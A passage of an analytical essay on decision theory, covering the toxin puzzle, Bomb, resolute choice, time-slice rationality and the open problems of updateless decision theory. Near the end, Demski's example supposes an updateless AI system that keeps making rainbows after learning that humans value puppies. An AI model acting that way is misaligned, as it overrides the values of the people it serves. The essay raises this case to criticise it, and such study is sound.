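It also excuses some odd behavior. In Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus, the traveller starts halfway between the two cities, an hour from each. He has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. As he walks toward one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns around. He goes back and forth for four hours, although he is tired and thirsty and could have foreseen all this. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would go straight to one of the cities.

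Meacham rejects the principle because adding options creates a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice in that problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original one. He raises the same objection to defending CDT by imagining agents who can randomize. Omniscience would help agents too, but we don't ignore a theory's bad results because they affect only people who aren't omniscient. He does accept the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against a particular theory if no theory could avoid it without the agent binding herself. That doesn't excuse Eve's loss, because a follower of cohesive decision theory could stop in time without binding herself.

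Wells uses Meacham's argument to answer followers of EDT who say they would do well in Wells's problem if they could bind themselves to look at the light and then take the box for free. Followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, and they still make money, so the inability to bind oneself can't explain the difference. This is convincing, but the same reasoning makes Satan's Apple a problem for CDT. Eve's inability to bind herself can't explain why she does worse than a follower of cohesive decision theory who can't bind herself either. Wells treats infinite sequences of choices as a special case. This has some merit because Eve has no best place to stop, but many stopping points are clearly better than never stopping.

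### A problem for every theory

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that for any decision theory X, there is a fair problem in which X's followers do worse than some other agents. In the counterexample, an agent may take only one of two boxes. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it. The agent knows all of this.

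| X permits taking | Opaque box contains | Followers of X get | Someone else can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If X permits at least one act in every problem, one of these rows must apply to it. For each row, we can describe a rival theory whose followers never do worse than followers of X and sometimes do better.

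This problem is hard to dismiss as unfair. Whoever fills the boxes only needs to work out what X permits, and doesn't need to predict the agent or know which theory she follows. Everyone finds the same boxes and has the same opportunities, so Wells's objection to Newcomb's problem doesn't apply. The problem also seems to meet Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, because each agent's payoff depends only on which box she takes.

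Tightening the condition to exclude any problem whose rules mention a decision theory would not be enough, because someone could fill the boxes by consulting a computer program without knowing that it implements X. If we also exclude problems in which anyone works out what X recommends, we lose versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent, which are some of the best examples for the argument from winnings.

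Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a different remedy in a footnote about a similar case, in which someone punishes anybody who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. They would compare how FDT agents do in that problem with how CDT agents do when the copy follows CDT. If we treat Skalse's problem this way, a theory that permits only the clear box earns its followers $1,000 in the version aimed at it, and no theory can guarantee its followers more in its own version. This removes the counterexample without assuming that any particular act is rational. However, Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to match up such problems in general. The remedy also compares people who face differently filled boxes, which is what two-boxers object to in Newcomb's problem.

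Skalse considers the reply that followers of X and of its rival don't face the same problem, because they have different beliefs. Someone who knows that she follows X can treat her taking the opaque box as evidence that it is empty, but a follower of the rival theory can't. This reply would also prevent one-boxers from comparing winnings in Newcomb's problem, because agents there who know which theory they follow have different beliefs about the opaque box. Ahmed's objection to Wells has the same drawback.

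Another reply is that X is right to permit only the clear box, since its followers would get nothing if it permitted the opaque one. But a follower of the rival theory who takes the opaque box and finds $2,000 doesn't seem to have made a mistake. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse doesn't know how to make sense of that.

A success-first theorist can instead accept the counterexample. Greene suspects that no theory is best in every problem, even with his restrictions, and he judges theories by how they do in the problems under study. He can still say that theories that recommend one-boxing do better in Newcomb's problem. But to rank theories overall, he also has to say which problems matter and how much, and he can't determine that from the winnings.

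## Why carry out a plan that no longer pays?

Average winnings matter to someone choosing a procedure, but an agent already carrying out a plan has a different concern. Resolute and updateless hitchhikers pay the driver even though he has already rescued them. The main objection to both is that they knowingly choose the worse of two acts at the only time they can choose between them.

### The toxin puzzle

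In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she intends at midnight to drink it the following afternoon, he will pay her a million dollars in the morning. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. Once she has been paid, she is free to change her mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

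Suppose she would give $10,000 to avoid a day of illness.

| | She intends at midnight to drink | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| She doesn't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Not drinking is $10,000 better in both columns, and by the afternoon she will know which column she is in, so she won't drink. But she can foresee this at midnight, and someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink; at most, Kavka says, she intends to form that intention.

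Kavka doesn't let the person offered the million dollars hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention. She also can't persuade herself that people who win also drink, because she is the first to receive the offer. In Kavka's view, intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He compares this to belief, since people can't believe something just because they would be rewarded for believing it.

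A sophisticated agent therefore gets nothing, while a resolute agent drinks and ends up with $990,000. A naive agent might do best. If she never asks whether she will follow through, she may collect the million by sincerely intending to drink, then pour the toxin away. But this works only because she is wrong about what she will do, so she couldn't adopt it as a strategy.

### Bomb

A day of illness is minor compared with a million dollars, but MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which following the plan is fatal. An agent who is the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one.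 The predictor, whose error rate is one in a trillion trillion, left a note saying she had predicted "right". The agent has a happy life and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. To see what an updateless agent does, suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, and that burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. The plans for what to do on seeing a bomb then have these expected costs.

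Take the left box: 10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁷

Take the right box: about $100

Taking the left box is the better plan unless such a death is worse for her than losing about $10²⁶. An updateless agent who sees the bomb therefore takes the left box, as MacAskill says a follower of FDT would.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Leaving the $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb also violates the principle, but the agent still gets a million dollars.

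Abram Demski replies in a comment on MacAskill's post that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and should judge those agents by how they do overall. Agents who would take the left box almost never see a bomb. Demski compares objecting to the exception with calling a bet at excellent odds unwise because it lost. This comparison supports adopting the plan better than it supports carrying it out, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in front of the bomb can still save her life for $100.

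The case also depends on what the simulated agent saw and whether the real agent trusts the set-up. Another commenter points out that if the simulated agent saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. A bomb would then mean that the predictor had made a mistake, and even an updateless agent would pay the $100. She would also pay if she had any realistic doubt about the set-up. If she had earlier thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone would plant a bomb whatever she was going to do, planning to take the left box would have an expected cost of $1,000. MacAskill can stipulate that she had no such doubt, but part of the horror readers feel may come from doubts they can't set aside so easily.

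### Two defenses of following through

David Gauthier first defended following through by arguing that it is rational to act on a disposition if it was rational to acquire it. He later argued that deliberation should assess whole courses of action. On this later view, the woman in the toxin puzzle should choose the act that makes her life go best among those compatible with the intention she sincerely formed. Pouring the toxin away isn't compatible with that intention, so she should drink it.

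In the 1990s Gauthier limited this defense, arguing that an agent should complete a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. This test gives different results in cases that updateless choice treats alike.

| Plan | If she completes it | If she had never adopted it | Complete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink the toxin | $990,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Pay the driver in the city | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Dead in the desert | Yes |
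| Pay on tails in Counterfactual Mugging | −$100 | $0 | No |
| Take the left box on seeing the bomb | Burns to death | −$100 | No |

An updateless agent completes all four plans. Gauthier's test matches what many people think about these cases, but it compares the wrong things if we ask what the agent should do now. In the afternoon, the woman can choose between $990,000 and $1,000,000, but she can no longer choose never to have formed the intention. Gauthier can answer that someone willing to compare those two amounts could not have formed the intention. That was a reason to be unwilling at midnight, but by the afternoon she has the money whether or not she carries out the plan.

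McClennen argues for resolute choice on the grounds that an agent who carries out her plans does better by her own standards. Suppose the billionaire relaxed his rules and let the woman hire a guard, for $5,000, to force her to drink. A sophisticated agent would hire the guard and end up with $985,000, while a resolute agent would drink without one and end up with $990,000. Resolute agents don't have to pay to bind themselves or give up good plans, as sophisticated agents do.

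This is a strong reason to want to be resolute, but less clearly a reason to drink, because the guard leaves the sophisticated agent no choice in the afternoon, while the resolute agent could still pour the toxin away. Kollin, who posts on the web forum LessWrong as SMK, has the impression that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or doubt that it makes sense, at least as a rule for choosing by one's preferences.

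### Good dispositions and bad acts

Derek Parfit argues, against Gauthier, that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. Chappell retells one of Parfit's stories in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. Tom is visibly disposed to carry out his threats whatever the cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbor Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that visibly disposes him to ignore threats whatever the cost. Tom sees this and leaves him alone, until one day a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die.

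Taking the pill was sensible, but ignoring the last threat looks as foolish as making it. One reply on the same forum is that updateless theories are meant for situations where others respond to what an agent would do, not to why she would do it. This answers another of Chappell's examples, in which a demon tortures people for being rational, but it doesn't answer Joe's case, because Tom responds only to what Joe would do.

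Gauthier's limited test would let Joe give in, since Joe would have been better off never adopting the policy of ignoring threats. But if Joe would give in whenever Tom really threatened him, Tom would have no reason to leave him alone, and Joe would be back to shining shoes. Joe can't get the full benefit of the policy without sometimes following it when the result is disastrous.

Parfit called cases like this rational irrationality. MacAskill dislikes the phrase because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. He would evaluate acts and dispositions separately, using CDT for each. Confessing can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if the right disposition is to stay silent, for example because others can tell which disposition a person has.

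*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that this leaves out situations an agent never anticipated when she formed her dispositions. It proposes instead a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In the post's version of Bomb, the agent reaches for the safe box, finds that she can't betray her past self, and takes the bomb. This makes her behavior easier to imagine, but it makes the choice rational only if she cares more about loyalty to her past self than about staying alive. The post itself presents following through as deliberately irrational.

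### Requirements that apply at a time

Those who criticize Joe judge his act by his situation when Tom makes the last threat. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends a view that would justify this. It consists of two theses:

- Synchronicity: what attitudes a person ought to have at a time doesn't depend directly on her attitudes at other times.
- Impartiality: in determining what attitudes she ought to have, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

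The view's opponents believe in diachronic requirements, which concern how a person's attitudes or acts fit together over time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls such a requirement fundamental if someone can violate it without violating any requirement that applies at a single time. A fundamental duty to carry out one's plans would be an example.

Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden points out that we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her present evidence without settling that dispute. He also argues that rationality means being sensible from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present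 mental state, so the past matters only through its effects on that state.

Both arguments are about belief, and the first is weaker when applied to plans. Suppose that before she entered the machine, the woman had intended to drink the toxin. If her intention gives only her a reason to drink, each duplicate does need to know whether she is that woman. Promises are similar, since they normally bind only the person who made them. For plans, Hedden can rely on his earlier claim that nobody chooses a whole sequence of acts at one time.

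If time-slice rationality is true, abandoning a plan is not irrational in itself. A woman who at midnight intends to drink the toxin, and the next afternoon pours it away, can be rational both times.

Some critics think Hedden's view leaves out too much. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* observes that a student who wants a degree must choose a subject and stick to it, which seems to require a stable plan. Snedegar argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) that rationality includes at least one norm over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Podgorski argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that norms can govern processes, such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments don't affect these norms. Hedden allows that such norms may exist if they derive from requirements at a time.

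These criticisms could be correct without supporting the resolute agent. The student usually has present reasons to continue, including the courses she has already passed. A norm to fill in the details of a plan applies while an agent still has the plan. Neither requires her to keep a plan after learning that it now leads to a worse result.

### Intending and binding

DiGiovanni uses Hedden's time-slice view of rationality to argue against the claim that rational agents must be dynamically consistent. He treats a person before and after she sees the boxes in Transparent Newcomb as two agents who share values but have different evidence. On this view, neither has necessarily made a mistake if their combined acts leave both worse off. The earlier agent ought to bind the later one to take one box if she can. But merely intending that the later agent take one box doesn't bind or oblige her to,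 just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

An obvious objection is that people rely on their intentions all the time. DiGiovanni answers that in most ordinary cases the agent learns nothing relevant between intending and acting, or the intention already settles what she will do. He also thinks a person's later feelings help her keep ordinary intentions. Someone who has decided to go to the gym may feel bad about turning back, but DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes when the money is in plain view.

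Someone might also argue that the later agent chooses a policy, and that taking one box is the best policy even by her values. DiGiovanni replies that it is best only from the standpoint of someone still uncertain about what the boxes contain, so the argument assumes that she should take that standpoint. His reply is fair, but he assumes that rational choice means doing best by one's present evidence, and Meacham has replied to critics of cohesive decision theory that this assumption also begs the question.

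DiGiovanni's answer to an argument from Joe Carlsmith is less convincing. Carlsmith observes that the hitchhiker in the desert would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm if she failed to pay in the city, and he asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the hitchhiker's mother, on meeting them in the city, shouldn't burn $5 because the harmless driver demands it. But the driver's decision to rescue the hitchhiker didn't depend on predicting what her mother would do. If it had, Carlsmith's question would apply to the mother too. DiGiovanni could still say that neither woman gains anything by complying once the rescue is over, but the comparison doesn't support that claim.

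DiGiovanni accepts that it may be worth convincing oneself in advance that updateless choice is rational. But he worries that people overestimate what their intentions can do. If an agent's intention didn't determine what she would do, an accurate predictor would not have rewarded her for it. She might later give up money to honor a commitment that never earned her anything.

### Would either procedure recommend itself?

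An agent can also use a decision procedure to choose which procedure to use. Richard Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if it is among the choices it permits. Kollin raises the possibility of applying this test to sophisticated and resolute choice. Kollin suspects that sophisticated choice may undermine itself, but thinks the answers aren't obvious and may depend on how we interpret the two procedures.

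In the toxin puzzle, the answer also depends on when the agent asks. The evening before, a sophisticated agent predicts that she will get nothing if she stays sophisticated and $990,000 if she becomes resolute, so sophisticated choice recommends becoming resolute. If she asks again the next afternoon, with the million in her account, sophisticated choice recommends becoming sophisticated again to avoid a day of illness.

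If a resolute agent's past plans affect what she now has reason to do, she will still want to be resolute in the afternoon, because she planned to remain so. But if resoluteness is only the ability to force herself through a plan, by the afternoon she will wish she didn't have it.

Failing Pettigrew's test counts against sophisticated choice as a procedure to follow, but less against the idea behind it, that a rational act is the best one available when the agent acts. MacAskill points out that checkmate decides who wins at chess, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a standard for judging acts can be right even if people would meet it more often by not thinking about it. The toxin puzzle raises a further difficulty, because the resolute agent knowingly fails to meet the standard when she drinks.

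### Rules chosen before the data

Statisticians face a similar choice between resolute and sophisticated planning, though no predictor is involved. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) study rules that a researcher chooses before seeing the data and may not want to follow afterwards.

One popular approach is to choose the rule with the smallest maximum regret. For each hypothesis about how well two treatments work, a rule's regret is how far its average results fall short of what someone who knew the truth could achieve. If coin tosses assign people to the treatments, one such rule scores each treatment by its number of successes minus half the number of people who received it, and picks the treatment with the higher score.

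Lim and Park take an example from the economist Jörg Stoye in which treatment 0 succeeds for 550 of 1,000 people and treatment 1 succeeds for 99 of 100.

Treatment 0: 550 − 500 = 50

Treatment 1: 99 − 50 = 49

The rule picks treatment 0, although its success rate is 55% and treatment 1's is 99%. Lim and Park ask what beliefs would make this reasonable. The beliefs that justify the rule before the data are seen, known as least favorable priors, all imply that the success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The difference estimated from the data is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2.

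Fair coin tosses would almost never divide 1,100 people so unevenly, and such a split is even less likely than the predictor's mistake in Bomb. But the problem also arises with less unusual results. In simulations with 1,000 people, Lim and Park find that the rule picks treatment 0 with non-negligible probability when a standard statistical test favors treatment 1, especially if success rates are close to 0 or 1.

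In the other main example, a government is considering a policy and has two studies from other populations. The effect in the first population may differ from the effect at home by up to 2 units, and the effect in the second by up to 1. The first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second an effect of −0.05, each with a standard error of 1. A government following the minimax-regret rule ignores the first study and rejects the policy. Yet even a cautious reading of the first study puts the effect at home above 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04.

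Lim and Park's remedy is sophisticated choice in Strotz's sense. The researcher adopts a rule that prescribes, for each possible set of data, what she will judge best once she has seen them. She can no longer claim the smallest maximum regret, but she will be willing to follow the rule.

This example is less of a problem for updateless agents than it seems. The conflict arises because the researcher guards against the worst case. If she instead assigned probabilities to all the hypotheses at the start and maximized expected utility, the rule that was best in advance would also prescribe the best act after she saw the data. Resoluteness also lacks the benefit it has in the toxin puzzle, since nobody rewards the researcher for being someone who would choose treatment 0.

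## From which earlier beliefs should an updateless agent plan?

An updateless agent's choice depends on the earlier probabilities she uses to rank plans. In Counterfactual Mugging, a predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 if he predicted she would pay on tails. Suppose his predictions are always right, and let h be her earlier probability of heads.

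Pay on tails: h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100 = $10,100h − $100

Refuse on tails: $0

Paying is the better plan only if h is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. With a fair coin, the plan to pay has an expected value of $4,950. If she had already examined the coin and given heads a 0.5% chance, the expected value would be −$49.50, and she would refuse. If her "earlier" beliefs include the result of the toss, h is zero and she refuses, as a follower of EDT or CDT would. The advice to plan from earlier beliefs is therefore incomplete until we say which ones. Philosophers call an agent's starting beliefs her prior.

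### A prior with too much in it

The person who describes a decision problem usually supplies the prior as well. As Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out, when we hear that the coin has landed tails, we infer that the chance was even beforehand and evaluate plans using that probability. A real agent has to learn that she is facing this predictor, so she must have started with a prior broad enough to let her learn it. Such a prior also gives some probability to very strange worlds.

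Demski imagines an agent who initially thought she had a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in Lizard World. The lizards reward anyone who plans to refuse muggers on Earth. If the reward is worth L dollars, the plans have the following values.

Pay on Earth: 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475

Refuse on Earth: 0.5 × L

She refuses if L is above $4,950, even if she has known since childhood that she lives on Earth. Making the lizards less likely doesn't solve the problem, because at a probability of one in a million, a reward of $5 billion would have the same effect. Updateless decision theory (UDT) gives its usual answers only if the prior contains nothing like this, which Demski thinks is a large assumption.

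Demski also describes a predictor who comes back every week and uses the same coin toss each time. If the coin landed tails, he asks for another $100 each week. If it had landed heads, he would have brought another $10,000 each week. The sums don't change, so an updateless agent pays forever. By the hundredth week she has given up $10,000 because of a heads result that she has known for almost two years didn't happen. Demski expects that many people who would pay once will begin to feel foolish as the payments continue.

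### Using a digit of pi as the coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, he gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been even. An agent who doesn't know the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, values paying at $4,950, as before. But if she then calculates the digit and finds that it is even, she would be paying for the sake of something impossible, because the digit could never have been odd in the way that a coin that landed tails could have landed heads.

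There is still a case for paying. Before she did the calculation, she would have accepted a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and a plan to pay amounts to the same bet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* accepts this reasoning for an agent that can't compute the digit. The right choice is less clear for an agent that can.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* contains the objection that the problem isn't well defined if she checks the digit herself. When the digit is odd, the predictor has to forecast what she would do after verifying that it is even, but a correct check would show her that it is odd. He could instead forecast what she would do if he told her it was even, which makes the problem coherent for an agent who believes him.

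She can't use ordinary probability theory to choose a starting point, because it assigns every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent who met that standard would have known the digit all along and would refuse to pay. A real agent has limited computing power, so her opinion about the digit depends on how much calculating she has done. She could plan from her beliefs just before she worked out this digit, before she worked out the tenth, or before she learned to multiply. The updateless procedure doesn't specify which of these points to use. If she goes back too far, she won't know enough arithmetic to score the plans.

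Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. An agent smaller than the world she lives in can't do this, because she will sometimes think of possibilities that had never occurred to her. They list being updateless about logic as an open problem. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to build an agent that is updateless about logic. The resulting agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations.

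### Soto's trade-off

Ignoring information can be useful in more ordinary situations too. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which a player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to an opponent. The opponent then states his probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. If she shows her low cards, he can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high ones, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, he says one half every time and she loses only 25 cents. An updateless player therefore hides a low card even though showing it would now save her 25 cents.

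Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this kind of protection always involves a trade-off. An agent who keeps her acts from depending on a fact prevents others from exploiting that dependence, but she can't use the fact herself. If she ignores the digit of pi, she can profit from Nesov's predictor, but she will give a poor answer if a quiz show host asks whether the digit is even. She could make an exception for quiz shows if she knew in advance that she would need the digit only there, but she usually doesn't know where a piece of information will be useful.

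Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides what to use, others can exploit her way of deciding if it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't, she is just being updateless, and her earlier beliefs have determined the decision.

Yudkowsky objects in a comment on the post that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information. She can learn whatever she likes and respond as her past self would have wanted, so knowing more can't hurt her. Soto agrees that she can learn, but his concern is that her prior determines which facts she lets affect her actions, and may do so badly. Yudkowsky's point holds when we judge plans by the agent's own prior. But a procedure's average payoff depends on how often situations actually arise, so a plan that is best by a poor prior can have a low average payoff.

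Another commenter proposes that agents update on calculations but not on observations. Such agents would lose money to predictors who use digits of pi, but these predictors may be rare, and the agents could sometimes bind themselves in advance. A review of Demski's essay similarly recommends a fixed prior about physics and ordinary learning about logic. Soto doubts that we can draw a sharp line between the two kinds of information. He also worries that some agents would still try to gain an advantage by ignoring logical facts, which matters when agents have to deal with one another.

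### Two drivers who commit too early

Two drivers are heading straight for each other in a game of Chicken. The table gives one driver's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | −0.5 | −1 |
| She goes straight | 0 | −10 |

Each driver can either commit now to going straight or wait. A driver who waits will swerve if she sees that the other has committed, and if both wait, both will swerve. Let c be one driver's probability that the other will commit now.

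Commit: c × (−10) + (1 − c) × 0 = −10c

Wait: c × (−1) + (1 − c) × (−0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5c

Committing is better if c is below about 5%. Suppose both drivers put it at 2%. Each values committing at −0.2 and waiting at −0.51, so both commit, and they crash. Each loses 10, whereas she would have lost only 0.5 if both had waited. Each driver chose the best plan by her own prior, but both priors were badly wrong.

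More thought might have corrected them, but Soto points out that a driver can have a reason not to think further. If she works out that her opponent is likely to be aggressive, she will want to swerve, and an opponent who foresees this can safely be aggressive. She may therefore want to commit before she learns any more. When several agents reason this way, each tries to commit first, which is known as a commitment race.

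One reader of Soto's post suggests resisting a driver who has committed herself to going straight. If the second driver goes straight with probability r instead of always swerving, the first driver expects to lose 10r, which is more than the 0.5 she would lose if both swerved, provided r is above 5%. Resisting at 5% adds fairly little to the second driver's expected loss, which rises from 1 to 1.45. But resistance works only if the first driver foresees it and gives way. Soto replies that the first driver may have a different idea of what is fair and may have decided to punish resistance. Whether to resist then depends again on what each driver believed at the start.

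Soto thinks strong updateless commitments might make such conflicts worse. He is answering people who expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid the conflicts by being updateless. The example of the two drivers shows how commitments can make conflicts worse when each agent's prior underestimates the chance that the other will commit, but it doesn't show how often agents would have such priors.

### Open-minded updatelessness

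Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider an agent who thinks of a possibility that was missing from her prior. A closed-minded agent keeps to her original plan, while an open-minded agent revises her prior by asking what probability she should have given the new possibility at the start. She then switches to the plan that is best by the revised prior, among those that fit what she has already done.

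In their version of Chicken, the other driver is a perfect predictor who moves first. He goes straight if he foresees that she would then swerve, and otherwise he swerves. She plans to go straight whatever he does, so she expects to lose nothing. Then she sees him going straight, and she thinks for the first time of reckless drivers, who never swerve. Let c now be the probability she should have assigned at the start to the other driver being reckless.

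Go straight whatever he does: −10c

Swerve if he goes straight: −1

If c is above 10%, she should swerve. If she decides that she should have considered reckless and normal drivers equally likely, going straight is worth −5, so she swerves. If she settles on a 5% chance of a reckless driver, going straight is worth −0.5, so she keeps going. Yet she can see him coming, and a normal predictor would have swerved, so she is certain to crash. An open-minded agent adds new possibilities to her prior, but she still doesn't update it on what she sees.

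Being open-minded also lets others exploit her. If c is 50%, a normal predictor can foresee that if he goes straight, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve. So he goes straight, and she loses 1. Had she been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever revising it would let others exploit her like this, but then she would crash into every reckless driver. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the plan that is best by her revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer that she follow the best plan, and accept that others will sometimes exploit her.

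She might try to avoid the problem by reserving some probability for things she hasn't thought of. In a reply to readers of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one of the proposal's authors agrees that she should, but notes that she must still decide what to do once she thinks of a specific possibility. The proposal also doesn't specify what probability she should have started with, and in this example her life may depend on whether it is 5% or 15%.

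Demski would let agents change their priors for more reasons than this, since they may still be working out which prior is correct. He considers requiring that they eventually take every fact into account. For example, an agent could always plan from what she believed a year ago. She would pay the weekly mugger for a year and then stop, but she would still pay a mugger who had just tossed a new coin. This lets her learn but makes her dynamically inconsistent, because before the first toss she would have bound herself to pay forever. Demski doesn't fully endorse the requirement and offers it mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning.

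### Geometric updatelessness

Demski's other approach is to treat the choice of a plan as a negotiation between hypotheses about the world. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) works as follows:

1. Divide the possible worlds into sets, one for each hypothesis.
2. Find the fallback, which is the plan an agent would follow if she updated on her evidence in the ordinary way.
3. For each hypothesis, work out how much better a proposed plan would be than the fallback if that hypothesis were true.
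4. Among the plans that make no hypothesis worse off, choose the one for which the product of these gains is largest.

Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. Because it multiplies the gains, a large benefit under one hypothesis can't make up for a loss under another.

In Demski's example, an AI system is unsure whether humans value puppies or rainbows. At first it considers the two equally likely, but it will soon learn which is true. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Unusually, the example assumes that humans care equally about what the system does in the actual world and what it would have done in the other possible world.

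| Plan | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless system always makes rainbows, even after it learns that humans value puppies. Under the geometric proposal, the fallback is to make whichever humans value. More rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so no plan improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, and the system can keep to it. Doing so lowers its expected value by 5 points under its own prior but guarantees that it won't ignore what humans turn out to value.

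One reader replies that if humans care equally about both worlds, the system should make rainbows everywhere. Demski answers that this would be right if the even odds described a mixture of things humans want. If the odds instead describe uncertainty about what humans want, he thinks the geometric plan is better whatever their true values are. That claim is too strong. The plan is never worse than ordinary updating, but if humans value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the geometric plan only 100.

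The result also depends on how we divide up the worlds. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in Counterfactual Mugging, the agent refuses to pay, because refusing is the fallback and paying would make things worse under tails. If we put heads and tails in the same set, she pays. Demski recognizes in an earlier essay that the tails branch has nothing to gain from such a bargain, and asks us to imagine that it agrees to pay as part of some larger deal.

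He then supposes that the agent has $500, that the predictor will make his offer five times based on a single coin toss, and that she maximizes the product of her final wealth on heads and her final wealth on tails.

| Times she agrees to pay | Money on heads | Money on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
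| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice, which matches the feeling that the mugger's offer is worth accepting, but not indefinitely. However, the calculation assumes that she would have nothing on either result if the bargain failed. If she would instead refuse and keep her $500, every payment leaves her worse off on tails.

Demski acknowledges another weakness. If two hypotheses rank plans in exactly opposite orders, no plan can improve on the fallback under both, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero. The agent is then indifferent between the fallback and a plan that would do better under every other hypothesis. With a broad enough prior, every hypothesis might have such an opposite.

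### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT in 2009, wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He lists commitment races and logical updatelessness among the unsolved problems. He also points out that UDT assumes an agent can examine its own source code to work out how its choices correlate with others', which humans can't do.

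Another of his problems bears on the argument from winnings. Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and chance pairs them up for a prisoner's dilemma. As before, both serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves eight. The followers of UDT stay silent because they then serve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 years on average, whereas they would serve five if they all confessed. The followers of CDT confess and serve only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years on average. The updateless agents have an accurate prior and still do worse than the followers of CDT.

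Dai also doubts that UDT suits agents who care about themselves. Suppose someone will copy a woman overnight, so that two women with her memories wake up in rooms 1 and 2. The one in room 1 can take $100 for herself or have $1,000 sent to room 2. Before the copying, the woman would want the one in room 1 to send the money, because she thinks she is equally likely to wake up in either room, so sending would get her $500 on average and taking would get her $50. But once the woman in room 1 learns where she is, she would rather have the $100, if she cares only about herself.

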